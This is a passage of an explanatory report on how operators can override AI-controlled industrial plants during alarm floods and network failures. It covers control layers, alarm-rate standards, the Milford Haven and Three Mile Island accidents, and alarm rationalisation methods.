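# Keeping Manual Override Usable in AI-Run Plants During Alarm Floods and Network Failures

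## How can an operator override an AI-run plant, and what must work for it to succeed?

Manual override is a person's ability to reject, replace or stop what an automatic system is doing. Refineries, chemical plants, gas plants and power stations have needed it for decades, because automatic controls run most of their equipment while a few operators supervise from a control room. Companies are now adding AI software to those controls. Some of it only advises, and some adjusts the plant's targets or moves valves by itself. Operators still have to step in when the software errs, and they may have to do so while hundreds of alarms are sounding or the network that carries their commands is slow or down.

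Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to handle the abnormal conditions they cannot. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) credits the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge with identifying this division of labour four decades ago. An operator who has been mostly idle for weeks may therefore have to do a lot of work within ten minutes.

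### The layers of control

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, and cooling water running through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. The reaction's heat output rises steeply with temperature, but the heat the jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water. Above some temperature, the jacket can't keep up and the reaction runs away.

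At the lowest level of the control system, a feedback loop connects a temperature sensor to a valve on the water line. The loop compares the measured temperature with a target, called the setpoint, of say 80 °C, and opens the valve further when the reading is too high. Most such loops use a rule called PID, which calculates the correction by adding three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time, and one to how fast the error is changing. Together, the many loops that hold a plant's flows, levels, pressures and temperatures make up its regulatory control. They need little attention while the plant stays near the conditions for which engineers tuned them.

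The loops run in the controllers of a distributed control system (DCS), whose network connects the controllers to the operators' screens. The reactor's operator sees the temperature, setpoint and valve opening on her screen, where she can also change the setpoint or take the loop out of automatic. Readings travel from the sensor to a controller and then over the network to her screen, and her commands travel back over the network to the controller.

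Many plants already run two layers above the regulatory loops. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate several loops, and an optimiser above it looks for the most profitable operating point. Alhazmi points out that the predictive layer keeps the plant within its limits only while its model remains valid. An AI layer usually sits at about the same level. On the reactor, it might raise the setpoint from 80 to 83 °C because the yield is better there, and the loop beneath would throttle the water until the temperature reached 83 °C.

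The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from the other layers, with its own temperature sensor, logic and valves. At 95 °C it shuts off the reactant feed and opens the cooling fully, whatever the other layers are doing. An automatic protective shutdown like this is called a trip. How separate an SIS is in practice depends on how engineers wired it in that plant.

Real plants may use AI at several levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, lists the uses at each level. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies. Higher up, predictive models check for early signs of equipment trouble and recommend actions to operators. The agencies say large language models mostly belong in the business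 network, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

AI can also run inside the controller. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa made an "AI control block" a standard function of its CENTUM DCS in the November 2026 release. The block runs in the same controller as the regulatory loops, and operators monitor it from their usual station as they would a PID loop. If an AI block drives the cooling valve directly, no ordinary loop can take over when someone switches the block off, unless engineers have kept one ready.

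### What AI controls at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a unit washes raw natural gas with amine, a solvent that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then heats the amine with steam to release those gases so that the solvent can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves the natural gas dirty, and too much wastes energy. The right amounts depend on the weather and the composition of the incoming gas.

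The agents learned their task by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. Trial and error on a live gas plant would be dangerous, so Yokogawa built a simulator to train the agents and assess their reliability before connecting them to the plant. It then introduced them section by section, over three phases, until they controlled the unit's core process.

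The plant's existing CENTUM VP control system stayed in place beneath the agents. Yokogawa says the agents were tied into it to make use of the plant's existing safety functions. The trade magazine article *AI agency*, in Engineer Live, describes the safety functions and interlocks (fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a set condition holds) as remaining "fully intact". Neither account describes how an operator at Fadhili takes control back from the agents.

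The companies report using 10–15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, with a steadier process and significantly less manual intervention by operators. These are their own initial figures from an evaluation that was still under way, and the announcement gives no baseline period or count of interventions before and after. Fewer interventions are welcome in normal operation, but they also leave operators with less practice at running the unit themselves, which an override requires. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

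The Fadhili agents are not chatbots. Generative AI can already turn plant data into recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control", says Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*. CISA and its partners are stricter, advising that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. Researchers have started to test language models in simulation, where Alhazmi let them respond to plant upsets by choosing from a restricted menu of actions.

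### Five ways to override it

An operator who disagrees with the AI can reject its advice, switch it off, put a control loop in manual, trip the plant, or have someone operate the equipment in the field. Each option bypasses more of the automation than the one before.

The mildest form of override is rejecting the AI's advice. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, put the algorithm later used at Fadhili in charge of a distillation column in stages. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes one stage in which the AI proposed control values and operators entered them into the DCS themselves, so they could reject a value by not entering it. Emerson (2026) sells AI agents for power and water plants that work in a similar advisory way, and claims that operators "always retain command".

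If an AI only gives advice, an operator can override it by doing nothing. At ENEOS Materials, however, the AI went on to control the column directly for almost a year before the company formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). Doing nothing leaves such an AI in charge, and in an emergency the operator may well be too busy with something else to intervene.

Her next option is to switch the AI layer off and let the regulatory loops carry on without it. This often works cleanly, but the AI's last setpoints stay in place. If it had raised the reactor's setpoint to 83 °C, the loop will keep holding 83 °C until someone, or a program engineers wrote in advance, resets it to 80 °C. The switch also has to exist and be within the operator's reach. CISA advises plant owners to have vendors specify when AI features can be disabled, with the operator in control of that choice, and to make sure any process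 the AI runs can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

Putting a loop in manual goes one layer deeper. The operator sets the valve opening herself, at 60% for example, and only she adjusts it when the temperature changes. This is a takeover, because she has assumed continuing control of equipment that the automation was running. She can manage that for one loop, but a dozen at once during an upset would be hard for anyone.

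Sometimes the operator has to override the control loop beneath the AI as well. Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor has drifted and reads five degrees low. The loop holds the reading at 80 while the reactor is at 85. Switching off the AI doesn't help, because the loop uses the same bad reading. The operator has to find a second thermometer, take the loop out of automatic and set the water by hand. In general, an override has to act at or below the level of the fault, so someone must have a fair idea of where the fault is.

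An operator can trip the plant from the control room without working out which layer is to blame. One button stops the feed and opens the cooling. But a trip forfeits production and puts the plant through a shutdown and restart, when, as Alhazmi notes, process-safety incidents are concentrated. An operator may therefore have good reason to hesitate.

The last of the five kinds of override, and usually the slowest, is action in the field. A technician walks out to the reactor and opens a bypass on the cooling water by handwheel, closes the feed valve, or stops a pump at its local panel. This can work even when every screen in the control room is dark, but the control room must be able to reach someone who knows the right valve and can get near it safely. If the technician stays to regulate the water by hand, the action is also a takeover, unlike rejecting advice, switching off the AI or tripping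 the plant, which leave nobody with a valve to control by hand.

### What every override needs

Any form of override works only if the operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do, has a working route to the equipment, and acts before time runs out.

Operators depend largely on alarms to notice problems. An alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no response isn't an alarm, even if it appears in the same list. Competent automation can delay the first alarm. If scale builds up in the reactor's jacket, the loop opens the water valve a little wider each day and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The first alarm may come when the valve is fully open and no cooling is left in reserve. An AI layer that adjusts many variables together can hide a fault in the same way across a larger part of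 the plant. CISA urges caution with AI that acts directly on control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

To understand a problem, the operator must trace it to a piece of equipment and a layer of the system. A hot reactor may have a fouled jacket, a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a poor setpoint from the AI, and each calls for a different override. AI makes this harder when nobody can reconstruct why it chose an action. CISA recommends that plants train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

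The operator then has to weigh the certain cost of a trip against a hazard that may not occur. The AI layer may have been right for months, which is a sensible reason to trust it in normal running but much weaker evidence in a situation it has never encountered.

The route for the operator's command consists of the screen, the network, the controller, the wiring, and the valve, which must still be able to move. If she sends a technician instead, the route is the radio and the path to the reactor.

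An operator has only part of the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Suppose the reactor loses cooling and would burst 20 minutes later. The temperature alarm sounds at minute 6, and the reactor keeps heating up for 4 minutes after the feed is cut. The operator therefore has 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 minutes to notice the alarm, understand the problem, decide what to do and get the feed cut. If the SIS would trip the plant at minute 14, she has 14 − 6 − 4 = 4 minutes to avoid the trip. A technician who needs 8 minutes to reach the valve can still prevent the burst if she sends him within 2 minutes of the alarm, but he will be too late to prevent the trip.

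### What an alarm flood and a network failure each take away

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. A single fault can start one. When a cooling-water pump stops, the low-flow alarm comes first, then alarms for high temperature and high pressure in the reactor, then more from other units on the same water supply. The operator's controls still work, but she has more trouble understanding the situation. She may not notice the most important alarm in a moving list. Most of the alarms come from consequences of the fault, so she may treat a symptom instead of the cause. Several units seem to need her at once, which makes it harder to decide where to act first. These problems also take up time. Four minutes may be plenty to handle one alarm but far too little if she spends them reading two hundred.

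A network failure mainly damages the operator's ability to notice a problem and the route her commands take to the equipment. Loss of view means that she can no longer see the true state of the process. Her screen may go blank or, worse, keep showing 80 °C because that was the last reading to get through, so nothing prompts her to look elsewhere. Loss of control means that her commands no longer reach the equipment. Either can happen without the other. She may see the temperature climb but be unable to move the valve, or she may be able to move the valve but not see what it does. The controller near the reactor may still be running the cooling loop correctly, but she would have no way to tell from the control room.

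An alarm flood and a network failure can also happen together, because each lost signal may raise its own alarm. A flood by itself leaves every kind of override physically available, and the operator's difficulty is choosing the right one in time. In a network failure, she may know which override to use but have no way to carry it out. Switching off the AI and putting a loop in manual normally go through the same screens and network, so one failure can disable both. The trip button still works if it is wired to the SIS by a separate path, and field action is still possible if she has a way to send a technician.

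## What happens to takeover when alarms flood the control room?

An operator who puts a reactor's cooling loop in manual has to keep checking the temperature and correcting the valve until she can return the loop to automatic control. Every alarm from elsewhere in the plant interrupts that work. She may get one or two alarms in ten minutes during normal operation, but several hundred in the same time after a large piece of equipment stops.

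### How one stopped pump sets off hundreds of alarms

Suppose the reactor shares its cooling water with seven other units, and the cooling-water pump motor trips. The counts below are invented, but the mechanisms are common. Siemens (2021) lists redundant, cascading, chattering and wrongly set alarms among the reasons operators ignore alarms.

The pump triggers the first four alarms: motor stopped, low discharge pressure, low flow, and a standby pump that failed to start. Within minutes the eight units begin to heat up. Vapour that should have condensed stays in the vessels, so pressures rise, and liquid levels shift because less condensate is arriving. If three variables in each unit leave their normal range, 24 readings are abnormal.

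Most of those readings have more than one alarm. The reactor's temperature might have a high alarm at 85 °C, another at 90 °C and a third that sounds when the reading is too far from the setpoint. With three alarms each, the 24 readings produce 72 alarms, and the operator learns little from the later ones that she couldn't have guessed from the first.

Then some of the units trip. Engineers usually set alarm limits for a running plant, so a unit that has just shut down crosses many of them. Its feed pump shows low flow, its compressor low speed, and its outlet line low temperature. These readings are accurate, but they are normal for a stopped unit. If five units trip and each produces 15 such alarms, the operator gets 75 more.

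A few alarms also chatter, switching on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. The liquid in a drum, for example, may slosh above and below the high-level mark every ten seconds. Three alarms chattering at that pace add 180 in ten minutes. This brings the total to 331, all from one motor. The first alarm or two would have been enough to identify the cause.

Finding those first alarms can be hard. In 1993 and 1994, a Honeywell team spent five days at each of five plants in North America and Europe, interviewing operators, engineers and managers about upsets. Bullemer and Reising (2015) describe the visits in *Managing Human Reliability*. The visits led several companies to found the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium. Alarm flooding was a widespread concern at every site, and staff said it made upsets harder to diagnose and handle. The improvements the team asked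 for included a guarantee that alarms would appear in the order they occurred. Failed instruments made matters worse because operators often couldn't tell a bad sensor from a real upset.

### The rule of ten alarms in ten minutes

Three documents set the usual limits. The American standard is ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), from the International Society of Automation. Its committee also guided it into international use as IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, now in its second edition (2022). The third is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition (2024).

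IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as its example of a flood, drawing on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's guide. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes counting alarms in successive ten-minute intervals. If five intervals bring 14, 40, 8, 6 and 3 new alarms, the flood begins in the first and ends in the fifth. The intervals with 8 and 6 alarms are still part of the flood because neither count is below five, so a short lull doesn't split one upset into several floods.

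EEMUA published separate alarm-rate bands for normal running and for upsets in its 1999 edition. In normal running, it considered an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes very likely to be acceptable, one to two manageable, more than five likely to be too demanding, and more than ten very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 uses similar values. The table shows the looser bands for the ten minutes after a major upset.

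| Alarms in the ten minutes after an upset | Average time between alarms | EEMUA's judgement (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | More than 60 seconds | Should be manageable, but may be difficult if several need a complex response |
| 10–20 | 30–60 seconds | Possibly hard to cope with (a label added later by ASM researchers) |
| 20–100 | 6–30 seconds | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Under 6 seconds | Definitely excessive; operators very likely to stop using the alarm system |

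In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, an ASM Consortium study, Reising and Montgomery (2005) analysed months of alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. The average rate was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met EEMUA's target for normal running. None stayed under the upset limit of ten alarms in every ten-minute period. Two came close, though perhaps only because they had no serious upset in those months. Twenty-four had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The companies had supplied data mainly from their better consoles, so the typical control room of the time was probably worse. A plant can lower its average alarm rate and still have floods, because the average depends mostly on quiet days.

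### Where the number ten comes from

EEMUA's figures were mostly consensus estimates, and ISA-18.2 essentially reused them, according to human factors engineer David Strobhar in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). Industry engineers had asked whether the upset limit was realistic, and researchers tested it only after EEMUA had published it.

In the first test, which Reising and Montgomery summarise, Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) watched video recordings of operators responding to upsets in realistic training simulators. They sorted the operators' actions into types, measured how often each occurred and how long it took, and calculated an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. Earlier research on mental workload had suggested that people shouldn't be busy for more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly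 ten alarms in ten minutes.

The agreement with EEMUA's limit is reassuring, but it depends on an average of 49 seconds per alarm. An operator can handle a simple alarm in a few seconds, while one that needs diagnosis may take several minutes. The average is also based on the alarm displays of twenty years ago.

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators, control vendors and academics, paid Louisiana State University to run experiments. More than 30 students, trained on a pipeline simulator, responded to alarms at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per ten minutes. The researchers recorded how quickly the students acknowledged each alarm and began corrective action, and whether that action was correct. Performance was almost identical at rates from 1 to 10. It fell significantly at 20, but less when the screen grouped alarms by priority.

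This result supports EEMUA's guideline for upsets, which put the limit of what is manageable at ten alarms in ten minutes. The students faced each rate for only ten minutes, which is closer to an upset than to normal running. Strobhar told Automation World that the result seemed to contradict EEMUA, which had called ten alarms in ten minutes very likely to be unacceptable, but that label applies to an average during normal running, when an operator also has a full day's other work.

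The second experiment used working refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who faced 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, participants took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds. Someone who needs 26 seconds for each would fall another 6 seconds behind with every alarm and handle about 138 of the 180 alarms in an hour. The researchers saw a queue form at that rate. The operators protected the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

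These operators needed only half of the 49 seconds that Reising, Downs and Bayn had estimated, likely in part because they had nothing else to do. The researchers had removed all other tasks to find the upper limit, and Strobhar and his co-author Craig Harvey caution that alarm rates have limited meaning without a figure for the rest of the workload. The experiment also used a pipeline simulator, and a refinery upset may take longer to diagnose.

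### The time left for a takeover

Manual control is a large part of that other workload. If an operator spends a share *m* of her time on it, and each alarm takes *t* seconds, then with the 80% ceiling she can deal with about

600 × (0.8 − *m*) / *t*

alarms in ten minutes. With no manual control and 49 seconds per alarm, the answer is just under 10. Suppose she has taken over three loops and each needs ten seconds of attention a minute. Half her time is gone, and her capacity drops to between three and four alarms. Even at 26 seconds per alarm she could handle only about seven. These are rough figures, since people can speed up for a while and let some tasks slide, but an operator in the middle of a takeover is plainly well below the ten that the guidelines assume.

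In the previous section's reactor example, the operator had 4 minutes after the temperature alarm to avoid a trip and 10 to prevent a burst. At 49 seconds each, she could work through four alarms in 4 minutes and twelve in 10. If she took the alarms strictly in order and the reactor's was twentieth, she would finish with it after 16 minutes.

Like the professionals in the Louisiana experiment, operators skim the alarm list and pick out what looks urgent instead of working strictly in order. They can miss an urgent alarm if it has the wrong priority, or if they concentrate so closely on one area that they ignore alarms from another, two problems described in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017). A takeover encourages this narrow focus, because the loop an operator is controlling by hand will drift if she looks away for long.

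Too many alarms on ordinary days can also teach operators to ignore them. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry. The plant produced 300 to 400 alarms a day, and one incident brought 8,500 at about twelve a minute, or nearly twelve hours of continuous flood. The daily figure equals only two or three alarms every ten minutes, about the same as the average in Reising and Montgomery's survey.

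### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several of its units. Operators shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracker running. The cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and a series of columns then separates them. Over the next five hours one of those columns, the debutaniser, filled with liquid that had no way out.

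The column's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists this among the causes. Liquid kept flowing in, the pressure rose, and the relief valves released hydrocarbons into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. The drum meant to catch liquid before it reached the flare overfilled. Liquid surged into a corroded pipe beyond the drum, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

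The most often quoted figure for the accident is 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, with two operators to deal with them. That is an average of one alarm every 2.3 seconds. At an assumed 5 seconds each, just reading the alarms would have taken one person about 23 minutes. If the two operators had divided the list perfectly, each would still have needed 11.5 minutes to read their share, which is more than the time available and leaves none to think or act. At the 26 seconds per alarm that professionals needed in the Louisiana experiment, 275 alarms amount to about two hours of work.

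Reading the alarms faster at the end would probably not have saved the plant, however. The operators needed to recognise the problem earlier. The high-level alarm on the flare drum sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, which was long enough by one rule of thumb. *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, puts an operator's chance of responding correctly to a dangerous situation at 90% if there are more than 20 minutes to carry out the shutdown. The rule also assumes ample indications that a shutdown is necessary, training in the right response, and an operator who is always monitoring the process.

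HSE found that the control-room graphics at Milford Haven gave no proper overview of the process and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. A screen that compared the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out would have shown that the valve reading was false. Without one, the operators were adjusting equipment around a blockage that they didn't know about.

HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. After taking over, the operators controlled many valves, but they needed an accurate picture of the plant to make each adjustment. Shutting down the cracker would have required them only to recognise that the unit was out of control.

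### False readings at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, misleading readings led operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to override automation that was working correctly. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal to open. It went out when the signal stopped, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

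Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the water. But another gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, so the operators concluded that the system was too full and cut the pumps back. Part of the core melted. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind, so the operators couldn't use it to check what had happened first. To reverse their decision, they would have had to doubt two instruments at once during the alarm flood.

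### Why earlier automation makes takeover harder

Lisanne Bainbridge argues in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation puts operators at a disadvantage before the first alarm, partly because it leaves them out of practice at manual control. A practised operator makes a few well-timed adjustments because she knows how the process will respond. An operator who is out of practice has to make a change, wait for the result and correct it, and she may make the process oscillate. She also can't easily tell whether a strange response means that the equipment is faulty or that she misjudged her last adjustment.

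The operator also becomes less aware of the plant's current condition. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been watching an automatic system has less of this knowledge than someone who has been controlling the plant for hours. She can't make up for this by watching more closely, because people lose concentration after about half an hour of looking at a display on which little happens. The reactor's operator has 4 minutes to avoid a trip, much less time than Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for the process.

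Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they are likely to have to do something unusual. They therefore need more skill and a lighter workload than average. But an alarm flood adds to their workload, and long periods of automatic running reduce their skill.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the reactor's loop does when scale builds up in the cooling jacket. Suppose the loop holds 80 °C with the water valve 50% open when the jacket is clean. As the scale thickens, the loop has to open the valve by two more percentage points each day. After 24 days the valve is 98% open and the temperature is still 80 °C. Then, on a warm afternoon, the cooling water arrives slightly hotter than usual, and holding 80 °C would require the valve to be 104% open. The loop opens the valve fully, but the temperature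 begins to rise and the operator gets her first alarm.

The operator puts the loop in manual and finds that the valve is already fully open, so it can provide no more cooling. She must now cut the feed, find another source of cooling or trip the reactor while the temperature climbs. If she had been setting the valve by hand, she would have noticed weeks earlier that it had to be opened a little more each day.

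An AI layer that adjusts several variables can postpone the handover further. As the valve nears its limit, the AI might trim the feed or lower the reactor's setpoint to keep the temperature steady. The plant keeps running, but those adjustments use up reserves the operator might have wanted later. When the AI can no longer compensate, several variables may be at their limits at once, and their alarms will arrive together.

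Plant staff described parts of this problem to the Honeywell team in the 1990s. Abnormal situations often arose unexpectedly, when a disturbance became too severe for the DCS and the operator had to step in quickly. Bullemer and Reising report that manual interventions sometimes made an upset worse, because operators misjudged the situation, acted too slowly, chose the wrong action or typed the wrong value. Several operators said they found it hard to remember how to control the process once advanced control was running it. At every site, operators felt uncomfortable handling abnormal situations with their DCS training. The interviews covered only five plants, and the automation they describe was much simpler than today's AI.

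They also don't show how much slower or less accurate a takeover becomes after weeks of automatic running. The Louisiana experiments didn't test this either, because participants were responding to alarms from the start and never had to take back equipment that a controller had been running without trouble. The professionals in those experiments matched the students at ten alarms in ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. Chemical Processing concludes that veterans and novices look alike when the plant is calm. A manager who judges her operators on quiet shifts could therefore miss a serious loss of skill.

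Alarm floods and lost practice account for only part of the failures in major accidents. The ASM Consortium's researchers identified 624 failures of operating practice in the reports of 42 serious incidents. Bullemer and Reising attribute 46% of them to organisational roles, responsibilities and work processes, compared with 9% to monitoring and control applications and 7% to knowledge and skills. The most common single failure was the lack of a thorough programme for analysing hazards and telling staff about them, followed by weak leadership from first-line supervisors. In some of the incidents, the supervisor wasn't available to discuss the problem with the control room, so the operator had to decide alone whether to keep trying to save the unit or shut it down.

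## Which alarm designs keep the important alarms visible, and do they work?

The stopped cooling-water pump in the previous section set off 331 alarms in ten minutes, and the operator needed only a few of them. Engineers can delete many of the others in advance, suppress some during the upset, and design the display so that she can find the urgent ones. Plants and vendors report that these methods greatly reduce alarm counts, but researchers have less often checked whether operators then handle upsets better. In an experiment with working ethylene operators, cutting the alarms from about 250 to five made the work feel easier but barely changed the amount of material wasted.

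### One alarm goes through rationalisation

Alarm rationalisation is a review of every alarm in the plant, usually by a team of operators and engineers. Much of their work comes from default settings. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a control system may offer six or more alarms for a single measurement, and too many projects enable them all, at limits such as 10, 20, 80 and 90% of the instrument's range. In those projects, nobody has decided what the operator should do about any of these alarms.

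Suppose the team reaches the reactor's three temperature alarms, which sound at 85 °C, at 90 °C and when the reading is too far from the setpoint. Siemens says to ask whether each alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act to prevent a definite consequence, and whether another alarm already reports the same thing. The 85 °C alarm passes. The 90 °C alarm requires the same response, restoring the cooling or cutting the feed, but leaves less time for it, so the team deletes it. The team also deletes the third alarm unless someone can name a different action that it requires.

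The team then works out what happens if the operator misses the remaining alarm. As before, she has 4 minutes to avoid a trip and 10 to prevent a burst. The most common way to set an alarm's priority is with a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available, according to NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a US government technical bulletin. A small grid with invented values might look like this.

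| If nobody responds | Under 5 minutes to act | 5–15 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-specification product | Medium | Low | Low |
| Unit trip or damaged equipment | High | Medium | Low |
| Fire, toxic release or serious injury | High | High | Medium |

The reactor alarm gets a high priority whether the team considers the trip or the burst. An alarm that sounded when the cooling-water valve passed 90% open would have revealed the scale in the jacket several days before the reactor began to heat up. This alarm gets a low priority because the operator has days to arrange a cleaning. If she had only thirty seconds to respond, no priority would help, and the team should automate the action instead.

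Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* puts the choice of alarm limit near the end of the review, after the response time and priority. The limit and the response time depend on each other, so the team may have to revisit the response time after choosing the limit. Lowering a limit from 85 to 84 °C, for example, would give the operator more warning but also more false alarms. An AI layer can upset this balance by changing the setpoint. If it raises the setpoint from 80 to 83 °C, normal operation is only two degrees below the 85 °C limit, and an ordinary fluctuation may set off the alarm.

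The team records each alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action and response time in a database, and many control systems can show this information to the operator when the alarm sounds. If the plant's risk assessment relies on the operator's response to prevent a major accident, the alarm also belongs to the class called highly managed alarms. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells inspectors to expect more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for this class. Risk assessments typically assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. With a poor alarm system, the failure rate can approach one in two, according to Chemical Engineering Progress.

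### How many alarms should be high priority?

The usual target is for about 5% of alarms to be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains that ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 apply these shares to the alarms that sound, rather than to all configured alarms. A plant might configure only 50 of its 1,000 alarms as high priority and still miss the target badly if one of the 50 goes off 200 times a day.

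Some practitioners instead score every configured alarm, give the top 5% a high priority and accept whatever mix of priorities the operator then hears. An alarm's priority then depends on how many worse alarms the plant has, which is of little use to an operator who wants to know how soon to act on it.

Plants tend to give too many alarms high priority. In a student dissertation, Hills compared company alarm records with the standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard, which would be 25–30% of all alarms. Emerson treats a share above 15% as a reason to intervene. According to IChemE, most alarms at Milford Haven had the same high priority, so the operators couldn't tell which were critical. Grouping alarms by priority did help the Louisiana students at the highest alarm rate.

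*From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, describes how a Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, cut its alarm load by 84%. Most of the plant's alarms had been "critical" by default. Staff had left the alarm horn off since commissioning because it sounded so often, and operators sometimes failed to notice that utility equipment had shut down. A team with members from every shift reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours each time. That is at most 66 hours, or about 26 seconds per alarm, so the team must have settled many similar alarms together or done much of the work between meetings. After the review, the plant turned the horn back on. The paper reports that operators now notice utility failures quickly, but it doesn't give response times.

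### How deadbands, delays and plant states remove alarms

A deadband stops an alarm from repeating while a reading hovers at its limit. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h*. The alarm starts when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when the reading falls below *L* − *h*. Suppose a drum's high-level alarm has a limit of 80% and a deadband of 5%. Without the deadband, liquid sloshing between 78% and 82% would set off the alarm on every wave, but with it the alarm sounds only once, because the level never drops below 75%.

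An on-delay holds back the alarm until a reading has stayed beyond its limit for a set time, so brief spikes go unreported. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal, so a quick second crossing doesn't count as a new alarm. According to Siemens, ISA-18.2 suggests starting with delays of 60 seconds for levels and temperatures and 15 seconds for flows and pressures. A 60-second on-delay on the reactor's temperature alarm would use up a quarter of the 4 minutes the operator has to avoid a trip, whereas an off-delay wouldn't shorten that time. Siemens also cites an ASM study in which delays, together with other configuration changes, cut the alarm load by 45–90%.

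State-based alarming suppresses alarms that are true but expected. The controller determines the state of a unit, for example starting up, running or shut down, then looks up in a table which alarms apply in that state. At the Solvay plant, the low-pressure alarm on a pump's outlet used to sound whenever somebody switched the pump off. The new logic raises the alarm only if the pump is running.

The same table can turn on alarms that matter only after a shutdown. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) gives the example of an emergency shutdown. Stopped pumps and low pressures are expected then, so they shouldn't appear on the main alarm displays, but a valve that fails to close should. Once the shutdown is complete, the system can turn on extra alarms to detect unexpected changes in sections that should be isolated.

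The table below applies these methods one after another to the 331 alarms from the cooling-water failure.

| Change | Alarms removed | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 331 |
| Deadbands on the three chattering alarms | 177 | 154 |
| One alarm for each abnormal reading instead of three | 48 | 106 |
| No alarms for conditions that are normal in a tripped unit | 75 | 31 |
| No low-flow or low-pressure alarm for a pump already reported as stopped | 2 | 29 |

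The flood shrank by more than nine-tenths, but the remaining 29 alarms in ten minutes are still in the range that EEMUA calls hard to cope with. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports that a 2006 ASM project found a similar problem in real plants, where better configuration made floods much smaller but not, by itself, small enough for operators to handle.

Engineers can go further by hiding all low-priority alarms for a set period after an upset begins. Chemical Engineering Progress calls this the easiest technique and estimates that it removes about 80% of the alarms if the priorities are set correctly, which would leave about six of the 29. That estimate is probably too high for this upset, because eight units are overheating together and more of their alarms than usual will be urgent. Engineers can also combine the alarms from each unit into a single alarm, which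 the operator can open for details.

### Finding the alarms that remain

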